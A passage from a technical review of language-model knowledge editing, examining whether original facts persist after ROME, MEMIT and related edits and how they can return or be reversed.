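If edits needed abnormally high attention weights, this penalty should have prevented many of them. But it barely affected success on the edit prompt and lowered success on paraphrases by about three points. The penalty discourages excess attention without forbidding it, so some probably remained. A head can also promote the new answer strongly at a normal attention weight, because the edit changes the vector the head copies. These results are therefore evidence against over-attention in the first sense, higher attention weights, but they don't rule out the larger attention contributions that Holmov and colleagues measured.

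The signal may not need to be so large either. Gupta and colleagues stopped the search for the new value as soon as the new answer became the most probable token in all the contexts used for the search. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced the average probability of edited facts from 99% to 61% with EMMET, a version of ROME that edits facts in batches, and from 77% to 41% with MEMIT. Stopping early also raised efficacy after 10,000 edits in successive batches, from 85.0% to 93.0% with EMMET and from 49.7% to 65.8% with MEMIT, partly because later edits did less damage to earlier ones.

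Much of the excess therefore probably comes from a search that continues after the new answer has become the most likely output. Long sequences of edits add to it. Gupta and colleagues found that after thousands of MEMIT edits, the norm (overall size) of the edited matrices in Llama-3-8B grew to more than ten times its original value. Larger matrices tend to produce larger outputs, which lets the edited layers outweigh information from the rest of the model.

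### Do the MLPs help to suppress the original answer?

In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) also split the computation into attention and MLP contributions, but reached a different conclusion about the MLPs. They tested four editing methods on GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning, and in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt without changing any weights. They made 120 edits on each of two datasets and analyzed about 50 successes and 50 failures per method.

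They define the contribution of a component c to an answer y as the change in the answer's log-probability when the component's output joins the residual stream:

C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

Here h is the residual stream just before the component adds its output. Subtracting the unedited model's score from the edited model's shows what the edit changed.

For all four methods, middle-to-late attention layers gave the new answer most of its extra support, which agrees with *One Mask to Rule Them All*. This result was largely predictable for ROME and MEMIT, because the measurements cover only the last token, and the signal from those edits can reach it only through attention. In-context editing showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the pattern reflects how these models normally retrieve an answer rather than an effect specific to weight edits.

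The two studies disagree about the original answer. Cao and colleagues found that attention and MLP layers jointly suppress it in the middle of the network, whereas Holmov and colleagues found little change in the MLPs that follow the edited layer. Both studied ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, so the model and editing methods can't explain the difference.

The choice of measure might explain the difference between the two results. Holmov and colleagues measured logits, while Cao and colleagues measured log-probabilities, which also depend on the logits of all other tokens. Suppose Paris and Berlin have equal logits and no other token matters, so each has a probability of 50%. If a layer adds 3 to Berlin's logit and leaves Paris's unchanged, the probability of Paris falls to 4.7%, and its log-probability falls by about 2.4. Measuring log-probability would therefore show the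 layer suppressing Paris, when it only raised Berlin's logit. Some of the suppression that Cao and colleagues report could likewise come from increases in other tokens' logits. Tracking the original answer's raw logit at the last position, layer by layer, would show how much.

The two papers also seem to disagree about how much MLPs promote the new answer. One found that the edited MLP in GPT-2 XL had a large effect, while the other found that MLPs contributed very little to the new answer in that model and only modestly in LLaMA-2. Token position could explain the difference, because a strong signal at the subject's token doesn't affect the last token until attention moves it there.

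After taking these measurements, Cao and colleagues shifted the activations of an unedited model toward those typical of the new answer. Shifting attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL produced the new answer in 98.3% of cases, compared with 3.3% for MLP outputs in the same layers and 18.3% for attention outputs in layers 0 to 25. This shows that middle-to-late attention can control the answer. It is weaker evidence about how ROME does so, because the intervention supplies its own signal in place of the one a weight edit creates. Attention can also favour the original answer. Xie and colleagues traced some reversions to particular late heads.

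### Does the model still read out the original answer?

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, found that many of the components that normally promote Paris at the end of the prompt were not active after an edit. These components should have stayed active if the edit had only promoted the new answer more strongly than Paris. Friedman and Song used a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute for a model's MLPs that breaks their outputs into many features, each of which may respond to a recognisable kind of text. They recorded which features were active, and how those features influenced the answer, before and after single MEMIT edits to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2.

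One edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. New features appeared at the subject's last token in layers 7 to 10, within the range MEMIT had edited, and at the last position in late layers. The features that stopped activating were concentrated at the last position in layers 15 to 25. They included features that respond to mentions of the Louvre and the Grand Palais in Paris, and one for the French Revolution. Two other edits the paper examines in detail showed the same pattern.

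This suggests that the edit acts partly before the two answers compete in the late layers. Once the subject's vector points toward Rome, later attention heads may have less information about Paris to copy, and the features that depend on that information become inactive. Information about Paris could remain at the subject's token, or in weights that the edited model no longer uses on this prompt.

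The evidence is limited by the transcoder, which Friedman and Song did not train on the edited models or the edited facts. They used one made for the original Gemma-2 so that its features would keep their meanings. After an edit, its replacement score, which reflects how much of the computation its features capture, typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact. A feature might therefore seem to vanish because the transcoder no longer describes the model well. Many of the changes were also small. Across 500 edits, 27.2% of the features in the original graph became inactive, but only 3.2% changed by more than the variation seen on neighbouring facts.

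The silent features also appear to conflict with the success of the lens attacks on GPT-J. But the studies used different models and tools, and both results could be correct. The original answer might lose many of its supporting features and still rank among the top four tokens at some layer.

### Recognising an edited fact from hidden states

If a new answer reached the output the same way an ordinary one does, the late hidden states for edited and unedited facts should look alike. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, trained classifiers to tell them apart. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four methods and kept only the edits that also worked on a paraphrase. Each classifier took as input the last layer's hidden state at the end of the paraphrase, the model's 1,000 highest next-token probabilities, or both. Each was trained on only 126 facts, half of them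 edited.

The table gives the range of F1 scores across both models and both datasets, CounterFact and zsRE. F1 combines the share of edited facts that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| Editor | Hidden state only | Hidden state and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 46.2–49.6 | 46.2–49.8 |
| ROME | 86.0–96.8 | 90.7–98.0 |
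| MEMIT | 65.3–80.2 | 74.2–88.7 |
| MEND | 52.5–60.4 | 53.6–81.4 |
| MALMEN | 48.5–62.6 | 62.0–76.0 |

The scores near 50 for the unedited models show that the classifiers couldn't infer the labels from the prompts alone. MEND and MALMEN use a second network to compute weight changes, usually in the last few layers, and their edits were much harder to detect in the hidden states. For ROME and MEMIT, the classifiers could separate the two kinds of fact only after the edited layers. Classifiers trained on the original models also worked on instruction-tuned versions. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL on zsRE, they scored 95% on the tuned version and 96.6% on the original.

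These classifiers detect that a fact has been edited, not what the original answer was. Youssef and colleagues attribute the separation between edited and unedited facts mainly to the model's unusually high confidence in edited facts. The classifiers could detect that confidence even if nothing about Paris remained in the hidden state. Running them on edits that stop as soon as the new answer becomes the most likely, as Gupta and colleagues' do, would show whether any trace remains when the model is no more confident than usual.

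## What brings the old answer back, and how stable is an edit?

If an edited model still holds the original fact, anything that weakens the edit should bring back the original answer rather than some other one. If the fact is gone, the model has to guess, and it might place the Eiffel Tower in London or Madrid as easily as in Paris. The answer a model gives when an edit fails is therefore some evidence of whether the fact survived.

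A simple calculation shows when the answer should switch. Suppose that Paris led Berlin by m logits before the edit, and that the edit at full strength shifts the difference by g logits in Berlin's favour. If only a fraction β of that shift occurs on another prompt, Berlin's lead is roughly

βg − m

With invented values of m = 3 and g = 8, Berlin leads by 5 logits at full strength, but Paris leads by 0.6 if β is 0.3. The edit holds only while β stays above m/g, which is 0.375 here.

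Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, reach a similar conclusion from ROME's update formula. In their idealised version of the edited matrix, a paraphrase retrieves a weighted sum of the old values and the new one.

If the original answer returns on another prompt, that is evidence about the model's weights. It doesn't show whether the hidden states on the edit prompt still contain the answer, because the edit may have cancelled it completely there.

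### Prompts that mention the original answer

Xie and colleagues call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the original after a suitable prefix. They tested three kinds of prefix:

- a Wikipedia summary of the original answer, up to three sentences long
- the original answer repeated several times
- a question that contains the original fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" when the edit names a different president

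They applied seven editors to three models. The table shows the percentage of their CounterFact cases in which LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct gave the original answer. Without a prefix, efficacy was at least 94.9% for every editor.

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| r-ROME (a revised ROME) | 55.0 | 64.4 | 40.5 |
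| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

These aren't general rates, because Xie and colleagues selected cases that revert. They used ROME to edit facts that the unedited model knew and kept only the cases in which a prefix brought back the original answer. They did the same with MEMIT and MEND and combined the three sets. The Wikipedia column also seems to cover only 91 cases, since every figure in it is a multiple of 1/91.

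The selection also makes it hard to rank the editors. But Xie and colleagues didn't use PMET or AlphaEdit to select the cases, and these two still had the highest rates for two of the three prefixes, so the problem isn't limited to the editors used in the selection.

All three prefixes also name the original answer, which is a more basic problem. Language models often repeat words from their prompts, so a model that had never learned where the Eiffel Tower is might still answer "Paris" if "Paris" appeared several times in its prompt. A control could use the same kinds of prefix for a third city, such as Madrid. If the edited model then answered "Madrid" about as often, copying would explain most of the reversions.

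### Where the original answer enters the computation

To see how a prefix changes the answer, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model on the prompt with and without the prefix, then copied hidden states from the prefixed run into the plain run, one layer at a time. Copying states from the earlier layers at the subject's last token made the new answer less probable. Copying states from the later layers at the prompt's last position had a larger effect, making the original answer more probable than the new one.

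Logit lens results suggested that attention caused this reversal. At the last position, MLP layers lowered the original answer's probability, while a few late attention layers raised it sharply. When Xie and colleagues zeroed the output of selected late attention layers in the prefixed run and repeated the copying, the original answer no longer overtook the new one.

They then switched off individual heads whose output, read through the lens, gave the original answer a probability above 0.1. In LLaMA-3 edited with ROME, this lowered the original answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6%. The new answer rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%, so about 17 percentage points went to other tokens. The original answer was still more probable than the new one, so these heads account for only part of its probability. In the other five combinations of model and editor, the original answer lost 16 to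 25 percentage points and the new one gained 3 to 14.

Xie and colleagues also looked inside the heads by using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simpler parts. A head's output z can be written as

z = Σ λ_i u_i, with λ_i = σ_i (v_i · x)

where x is the vector that enters the head's output matrix. The singular vectors u_i are fixed directions in which the head can write. The coefficient λ_i sets how far it writes along each one and depends on the input x, while σ_i and v_i are fixed.

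Xie and colleagues set each coefficient to zero in turn and kept the 5% of directions that most supported the original answer. For one head in layer 27, the combined output of these directions had the original answer among its top five tokens in 64.4% of cases, compared with 4.5% for the new answer. Some of this difference comes from the selection itself, because they chose directions that promoted the original answer. A better test is to remove directions during a run. Removing the top 5% lowered the original answer's probability from 61.4% to 52.8% and raised the new answer's from 16.1% to 20.5%. Removing the top 10% brought the probabilities to 48.6% and 22.7%.

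Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads and singular vectors encode the original knowledge. Their evidence shows that these components help produce the original answer, but it doesn't show where the information comes from. The singular vectors are fixed, but their coefficients depend on the input, which here includes a prefix about the original answer. A head that copies "Paris" from that prefix could give the same results as one that retrieves a stored fact.

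Another finding is evidence against the idea that the prefix revives the original fact at the subject. In ordinary recall, early MLP layers gather a subject's attributes at its last token, so a revived fact should become stronger there. Xie and colleagues found that the prefix made the new answer harder to read at that token, such as in layers 5 to 15, but the original answer still ranked below it throughout the earlier layers. The prefix seems to weaken the new answer at the subject, while attention in later layers brings in the original.

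This doesn't rule out recall from the subject, since an answer can be present there without ranking high. But the result is not evidence that the original answer builds up again where ROME and MEMIT make their changes.

Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test where copying is less likely to explain the result. They trained a small LLaMA-3.2 model to stop answering questions about certain topics, then searched for token strings that made it answer again. Removing the top 10% of directions found in the same way lowered the probability of the original answer from 54.0% to 29.0%. But the test used only 50 samples, and a string optimised to produce an answer may itself push the model toward that answer. The training also suppressed answers without inserting new ones.

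### Prompts that only hint at the answer

Ordinary conversations can also weaken an edit without naming the original answer. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit that changes Tim Cook's employer to Amazon. After the question "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?", the edited model went back to answering Apple, and the logit lens showed Apple emerging gradually in the later layers.

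To test this more widely, Park and colleagues took facts from CounterFact and used the database Wikidata to find words connected with the subject, the original answer or the new answer. A language model then wrote a short sentence using each word. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one sentence mentions FIBA, the international basketball federation.

MEMIT edits succeeded in 90.9% of cases with no text before the prompt. Success fell to 69.1% after sentences with words linked to the original answer, and to 78.1% after sentences with words linked to the new one. Park and colleagues compared six ways of choosing these words and used the one that harmed the edits most, so typical conversations may have less effect.

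Since words linked to the new answer also lowered success by 12.8 percentage points, over half of the 21.8-point drop may be a general effect of adding a related sentence. The remaining 9 points fit the prediction that the original answer has an advantage when the edit weakens. Even this part isn't conclusive, because a mention of the iPhone would make Apple more likely in a model that knew nothing about Tim Cook. (A prefix need not consist of words at all, as Baser and colleagues showed by training input vectors to bring back pre-edit answers.)

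The effect of context looks different when a model must choose between the original and new answers. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, made 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The new answers were true, and the original answers were those the model had strongly favored before editing. They asked each edited model to choose between the two, with an "uncertain" option in some versions. The table shows the percentage of times it chose the new answer, with no added text and after a passage that supported one of the answers.

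| Model | No passage | Passage for the original | Passage for the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 |

After an edit with RLEdit, a newer editor, the model produced the new answer in 72.5% of cases when asked the question directly, but chose it only 41.9% of the time when given the alternatives. Producing the new answer therefore doesn't mean the model will choose it over the original.

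The AlphaEdit result is harder to explain by the survival of the original knowledge alone. If a passage only cancelled the edit and exposed that knowledge, the edited model should have chosen the new answer about as often as the unedited model did, 14.0% of the time, but it chose it only 5.9% of the time. The edit therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to its prompt and left it able to return to the original answer.

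Gu and colleagues then edited the same 1,000 facts twice more, first to a false answer and then back to the true one. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the current target in 79.4% of cases after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. In the second round, the model often returned to the answer it had given before any editing. This would be expected if the original knowledge survived the edits, but the test in that round didn't include the first edit's answer as an option, so it couldn't show whether the model still preferred that answer.

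*On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing* (Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori, 2026) uses second edits to undo changes made with ROME and MEMIT. Such a reversal is weaker evidence that the original knowledge remained, because the second edit supplies the original answer and would probably work even if the model had lost it.

### What replaces an edit after more training

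Fine-tuning on unrelated data avoids the problem of a prompt that gives away the answer. If the resulting weight changes weaken an edit, the original answer should return without a hint from the prompt.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested whether fine-tuning removes edits in 254 configurations of model, editor, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then trained them on commonsense questions or on questions that require combining facts. Fine-tuning weakened most edits. For MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits on zsRE, efficacy fell by an average of 38% of its value before fine-tuning when the whole model was fine-tuned, 29% with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and 30% with DoRA, a variant of LoRA.

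CounterFact scores are more informative here, because they compare the new answer with the original. The following scores are for AlphaEdit in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, in percent:

| Number of edits | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 66.0 | 61.0 | 48.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.1 | 52.4 | 56.9 | 48.6 |
| 10,000 | 87.4 | 37.9 | 37.2 | 48.5 |

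Unedited Llama-2 preferred the false answer in 20% of cases, so the scores should have fallen to about 20% if fine-tuning had completely restored the original knowledge. Most are closer to 50%, which is about what a model with no preference between the two answers would score. A mixture of intact edits and complete reversions could also produce these scores. The scores of 37 to 38% after 10,000 edits suggest that the model again favored the original answer for some facts.

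The result was very different in GPT-2 XL, where full fine-tuning after 1,000 edits cut AlphaEdit's score from 100% to 21.9%. This is close to the 22.2% that Meng and colleagues measured in the unedited model, so it looks like a complete return to the original preferences. But the same fine-tuning only lowered MEMIT's score from 93.4% to 92.6%. Such a large difference between two related editors needs replication.

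Cheng and colleagues also examined individual answers and found that a model that loses an edit doesn't necessarily return to its original answer. One model originally gave Paris as the city where the engraver Laurent Cars worked. An edit changed this to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. Another edit changed the country of origin of the television series *Savdhaan India @ 11* to Poland, and fine-tuning brought back India. The model may have recovered the stored fact, but it could also have guessed the answer from the title.

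Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured more systematically what replaces a lost edit. They used ROME to edit 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, one at a time, then fine-tuned each edited model on ordinary web text. They sorted the model's first output token into four groups: the new answer, the original answer, a related term such as another company or country, or something else.

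The new answer started with an average probability above 99% and fell quickly. Related terms took over much of the lost probability, while the original answer stayed low. One edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple:

| Stage | Most probable tokens |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 25.8%, Nokia 20.1%, "the" 10.7% |
| After the edit | Apple 99.2%, Nokia 0.4%, Google 0.1% |
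| After 0.4 passes through the text | Apple 29.7%, Intel 17.9%, Nokia 0.4% |
| After 2 passes | Intel 24.7%, Nokia 14.7%, Google 8.0% |

This is the clearest evidence against the prediction. The edit lost most of its strength, and the model still didn't go back to Microsoft.

Filtering the training data probably doesn't by itself explain why the original answers stayed low. Wen and Zhang removed every text containing the original answer or the main words of the prompt, and training on text that never mentions Microsoft might make the model less likely to name it. But they applied the same kind of filter to 100 facts they hadn't edited, and the model retained about 80% of those both before and after fine-tuning.

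Wen and Zhang measured only the output, which is not enough to support their view that ROME erases the original knowledge well. ROME's search lowers the original answer's logit while it raises the new one's, and fine-tuning might undo the increase faster than the decrease. The original answer would then remain suppressed even if the model still held it. Holmov and colleagues' mask worked on ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, which also counts against complete erasure, though their edits were in a different layer. Reading the hidden states of Wen and Zhang's models after fine-tuning would help to settle whether the original knowledge remains.

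The experiments show that edits are more fragile than facts a model learned in the usual way. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only five layers at a time, an edit at layer 10 degraded most when the five layers were centred on layer 10. Unedited facts survived about equally well wherever the five layers were. When only layers after the 40th could change, edited facts lasted as well as unedited ones. One would expect this if an edit depends on one matrix while an ordinary fact is supported by many.

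Cheng and colleagues report the opposite in one comparison, where fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning the whole model. But their scores for fine-tuning all of Llama-2, 98% and 90.55%, are identical to the DoRA scores for GPT-2 XL in their main results. The Llama-2 scores in those results are between 48% and 66% at the same numbers of edits, so they may have mixed up the two models in the comparison.

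Their measurements of hidden states suggest a simpler reason for the decay. Fine-tuning moved the hidden states much further than editing had, and in a nearly unrelated direction. The edits that disappeared had also caused smaller changes. A large enough shift could overwhelm a weak edit whether or not the original fact survived.

### Questions with several steps

Multi-step questions provide the strongest evidence that the original knowledge survives an edit. Suppose an edit changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. The model may answer Hartford when asked for the capital of Spain, but Madrid when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship. The old answer then returns even though the prompt doesn't name it and nobody has trained the model further.

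Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, traced these failures to layers that the editing methods leave unchanged. They first studied how unedited GPT-J answers two-step questions. At the last position of the prompt, the logit lens showed the unstated subject, such as Spain, most strongly in layers 15 to 17 and the final answer most strongly in layers 21 to 24. The earlier peak was absent when a single-step question named Spain directly.

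Zhang and colleagues then changed the hidden states to make the unstated subject less readable. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the final answer, while removing an unrelated token had no significant effect. A similar intervention on MLP outputs had its main effect in layers 17 to 21. They conclude that GPT-J retrieves the second fact in these deeper MLPs, at the end of the prompt. For a direct question, it relies more on early MLPs at the subject's token, which is where locate-then-edit methods make their changes.

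If so, an edit should work when the edited fact is the first step of a question and fail when it comes later. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PMET, a method closely related to MEMIT. On two-step questions, the edited model gave the correct new answer 64.3% of the time when the edited fact came first and 2.9% of the time when it came second.

A larger test used questions of two to four steps and also measured how often the model gave the answer that was correct before the edit. The table shows both rates, in percent, before and after editing.

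| Place of the edited fact | Original answer, before and after | New answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 38.4 / 23.6 | 6.0 / 12.1 |
| Middle | 35.9 / 35.7 | 16.9 / 16.1 |
| End | 44.3 / 41.9 | 7.0 / 6.5 |

When the edited fact came at the end, the model gave the original answer almost as often as it would have without the edit. Because it returned to that specific answer so often, some part of the model must still have supplied it.

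To test whether the deeper layers were responsible, Zhang and colleagues edited them as well, using two-step prompts. For questions with the edited fact at the end, this raised the rate of the new answer from 6.5% to 33.4% and lowered the rate of the original from 41.9% to 24.3%. In a separate comparison on a smaller set of multi-step questions, PMET alone scored 15.9% and the full method scored 28.4%. Two-step prompts without the deeper edits scored 15.1%, and deeper edits with single-step prompts scored 17.7%. The improvement therefore depended on combining deeper edits with two-step prompts.

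One result doesn't fit this account well. Zhang and colleagues also used prompts that encourage a model to write out its reasoning. If the model writes "Spain" before answering, the next step resembles a direct question, so the edit should apply. But when questions needed the edited fact in the last step, the PMET-edited model still gave the original answer in 43.2% of cases and the new one in only 11.9%. GPT-J may often have skipped the intermediate step, or it may have learned a direct association between the question's subject and the original answer. Such an association would also be surviving knowledge, but not the form that Zhang and colleagues describe.

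### Edits that reach too few prompts

Surviving knowledge alone doesn't make an edit fail. The original answer returns only when the edit is weak or absent on a prompt and another part of the model supplies that answer. The multi-step failures seem to meet both conditions. Reversions after a prefix may too, although copying could explain many of them. After fine-tuning, the edit clearly weakens, but the original answer often doesn't return, so surviving knowledge explains only some of those failures.

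A separate problem is that an edit may not carry over to other wordings of the prompt. Yan and colleagues edited Llama-2 to place Slovenia in Antarctica, and found that the edit could fail if the prompt used "Republic of Slovenia". They measured how closely the keys for different prompts matched the edited key, using a normalised version of the overlap in ROME's formula, in which an exact match scores 1. Rephrasing the subject generally lowered the score to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt left it between 0.2 and 0.9. In the invented example at the start, where an edit needs a β of at least 0.375, many of these prompts would bring back the original answer.

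Making the match broader only partly solves the problem, because the keys for different people and places also overlap. Yan and colleagues found unwanted overlap between the keys for Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, for example. They therefore trained an extra module to recognise different mentions of the edited subject and ignore unrelated ones, which raised success on their robustness tests by up to 66.4 percentage points.

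Neither the module nor Park and colleagues' method removes the original answer from the model. Their method searches for the new value with more varied prefixes and penalises differences between the resulting hidden states. It also made edits more reliable when other text came first. An edit can therefore become much more stable while the original knowledge remains in the model.

Some edits are unstable for reasons unrelated to the original answer. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) studied edits that teach a model a whole passage instead of a single triple. The model learned the new information in a form that depended on its context. It often failed to recall facts from the passage when asked about them directly, but the probability of the right answer almost recovered when the preceding text was put back.

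*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) suggests that editing methods may find shortcuts that trigger the new answer without teaching the model what the new fact means, because, like adversarial attacks, they look for a small change that produces a chosen output. Such an edit would fail wherever the shortcut didn't apply, even if the model had completely lost the original answer.

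## Can the old answer be restored without the original weights?

In a restoration test, researchers try to make an edited model give its old answer again, either by changing the weights a second time or by adding something to the input. Unlike a readout with a lens or a probe, the test succeeds only if the model itself outputs that answer.

An intervention that restores the old answer might itself supply that answer, as a second edit from Berlin back to Paris would. Restoration is therefore stronger evidence that the original knowledge remains in the hidden states if the method contains little or no information about that fact.

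### Deleting the largest parts of the edited matrix

Anyone who has the original weights can undo an edit by putting them back. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, looked for a way to do it with only the edited model, without knowing which fact had changed. They used singular value decomposition to write the edited matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

Ŵ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

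The singular values σ give the size of each part. The method deletes the k largest parts and keeps the rest.

This can work because a ROME edit is a single rank-one matrix, and it is large because it has to change the model's answer. The original matrix spreads its contents over many parts, up to 1,600 in GPT-2 XL. If the edit is larger than any of these and points in a different direction, it becomes the first and largest part of the edited matrix almost unchanged. To check this, Youssef and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the edit and the first part. It was 0.98 in GPT-2 XL and 0.77 in GPT-J, but only 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, where the edit was mixed into several of the largest parts.

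A short calculation shows what the deletion leaves behind. Write the edit as pqᵀ, let q̂ be the vector of length one that points along q, and suppose that v₁ equals q̂. Deleting the first part then gives

(W + pqᵀ)(I − q̂q̂ᵀ) = W − Wq̂q̂ᵀ

The edit disappears completely, along with the original matrix's response to the direction q̂. In the earlier worked example with two-entry keys, this would leave no output at k\*, but in GPT-2 XL, where keys have 6,400 entries, much of the original output can remain.

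The method therefore comes close to rebuilding the original matrix. It could restore Paris even if the edit had cancelled every trace of it in the hidden states. Its success is evidence that the edit left the stored knowledge in the weights, but not that the answer could still be decoded from the hidden states.

Youssef and colleagues tested the method on 310 single ROME edits per model, drawn from 31 CounterFact relations. They counted a reversal as successful if the repaired model's most probable next token matched the unedited model's. The table shows the results in percent.

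| Model | Original token after deleting one part | Best result (parts deleted) | New answer remaining at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 94.5 (11) | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 (14) | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 | 80.0 (15) | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 62.9 (13) | 26.1 |

They chose the best k using the same edits they tested on, but this probably made little difference, since the scores change slowly near their peak. In GPT-2 XL, every k from 9 to 15 gave a score between 92.6% and 94.5%.

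The repair also restored much of the rest of the output distribution. In GPT-J, the KL divergence from the unedited model on these prompts fell from 11.6 to 0.2. However, removing the edit didn't always bring back the original token. With the best setting, Llama-3-8B still produced a token that was neither the original nor the new answer on about 13% of prompts.

Other editors were harder to reverse. The best reversal rate after single MEMIT edits was 74.8% in Mistral-7B and 54.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that other stored knowledge uses little, which makes the changes less prominent among the largest parts of the edited matrix. Reversing its edits required deleting 475 parts from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL, which worked 81% of the time, and 2,162 parts in Llama-3-8B, which worked 64% of the time.

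Each of those Llama-3 matrices has only 4,096 parts, so the best setting removed more than half of them. The original tokens that returned may have depended heavily on other layers. That would still count as knowledge remaining in the model, but it would be weak evidence of what remained in the edited matrices.

After a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits, the method also restored the original token for 59% of facts in GPT-J and 67% in Mistral-7B. With AlphaEdit, the rates for 1,000 edits were close to those for single edits.

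### A restored token may not be a restored fact

These rates measure agreement with the unedited model, whether or not that model encoded the fact. If the unedited model continued "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at" with "the age of", the repaired model only has to produce "the" to count as a success, which a model with no information about Fairbairn could also do.

Such cases seem to be common. Youssef and colleagues show 20 randomly chosen ROME examples. In only seven of them did the unedited model's first word name an answer of the requested kind, such as "Athens" for the headquarters of the Hellenic Army. The repaired models reproduced the first word in four of those seven and in 11 of the other 13. Twenty examples are too few to estimate a rate, and one of the failures was harmless ("footballer" instead of "soccer player"), but they suggest that the overall score could overstate how often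 facts return.

Patil and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only facts the model got right before the edit. The same filter would make the reversal results much easier to interpret.

Even a correct first token doesn't guarantee the rest of the answer. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made edited models begin with the unedited model's first token and then let them continue. Only 37% to 57% of the following tokens matched the unedited model's, depending on the model and editor. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because two models can give the same answer and then continue differently.

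### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the largest parts of a matrix removes every edit in it, including useful ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried to reverse only chosen edits and keep the rest. Their method needs a list of the subjects and relations whose edits should be reversed, but not the original answers or weights.

It starts from the same decomposition and takes the 256 largest parts in GPT-2 XL, or the 512 largest in bigger models. Each entry of each vector u and v in those parts gets its own gate, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the entry. After rescaling the shrunken vectors to their old lengths, the method rebuilds the matrix:

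W_rev = W_rest + Σ σ_i ũ_i ṽ_iᵀ

W_rest contains all the smaller parts, which don't change, and ũ_i and ṽ_i are the gated vectors.

Training adjusts the gates so that the model's output on a paraphrase of each chosen fact approaches a target taken from a copy of the edited model without any of the largest parts. A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the subject's last one, which helps protect the other edits. When Jiang and colleagues left out the penalty in GPT-2 XL, the share of other edits that survived fell from 74% to 23%.

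In the main experiment, the researchers edited 100 CounterFact facts and reversed the edits to 50 of them. For the facts whose edits were reversed, the table shows the percentage of paraphrased prompts on which the top token matched the unedited model's. For the other 50, it shows the percentage on which the top token matched the edited model's.

| Editor | Model | Chosen facts, before reversal | Chosen facts, after reversal | Other edits kept |
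|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 21 | 96 | 74 |
| ROME | Mistral-7B | 31 | 84 | 90 |
| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 28 | 76 | 84 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 47 | 82 | 84 |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 24 | 62 | 70 |
| MEMIT | Llama-3-8B | 21 | 59 | 55 |

The old answer was harder to restore on the prompts used for the original edits. For ROME, agreement on the chosen facts rose from 0–5% to 59% in GPT-2 XL, 49% in Mistral-7B and 46% in Llama-3-8B. Since the gates were trained on paraphrases, part of the success in the table may depend on the wording. The edit is also strongest on its own prompt, so there is more to undo.

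Jiang and colleagues conclude that a moderate number of edits occupy largely separate entries within the largest parts of the matrix. Their results fit that view, but ordinary re-editing worked about as well as the gates. Using AlphaEdit to push the chosen facts toward the same target reversed 76% to 85% of the ROME edits and kept 85% to 94% of the remaining edits. The gates had a clearer advantage on zsRE, where re-editing often damaged more of the remaining edits.

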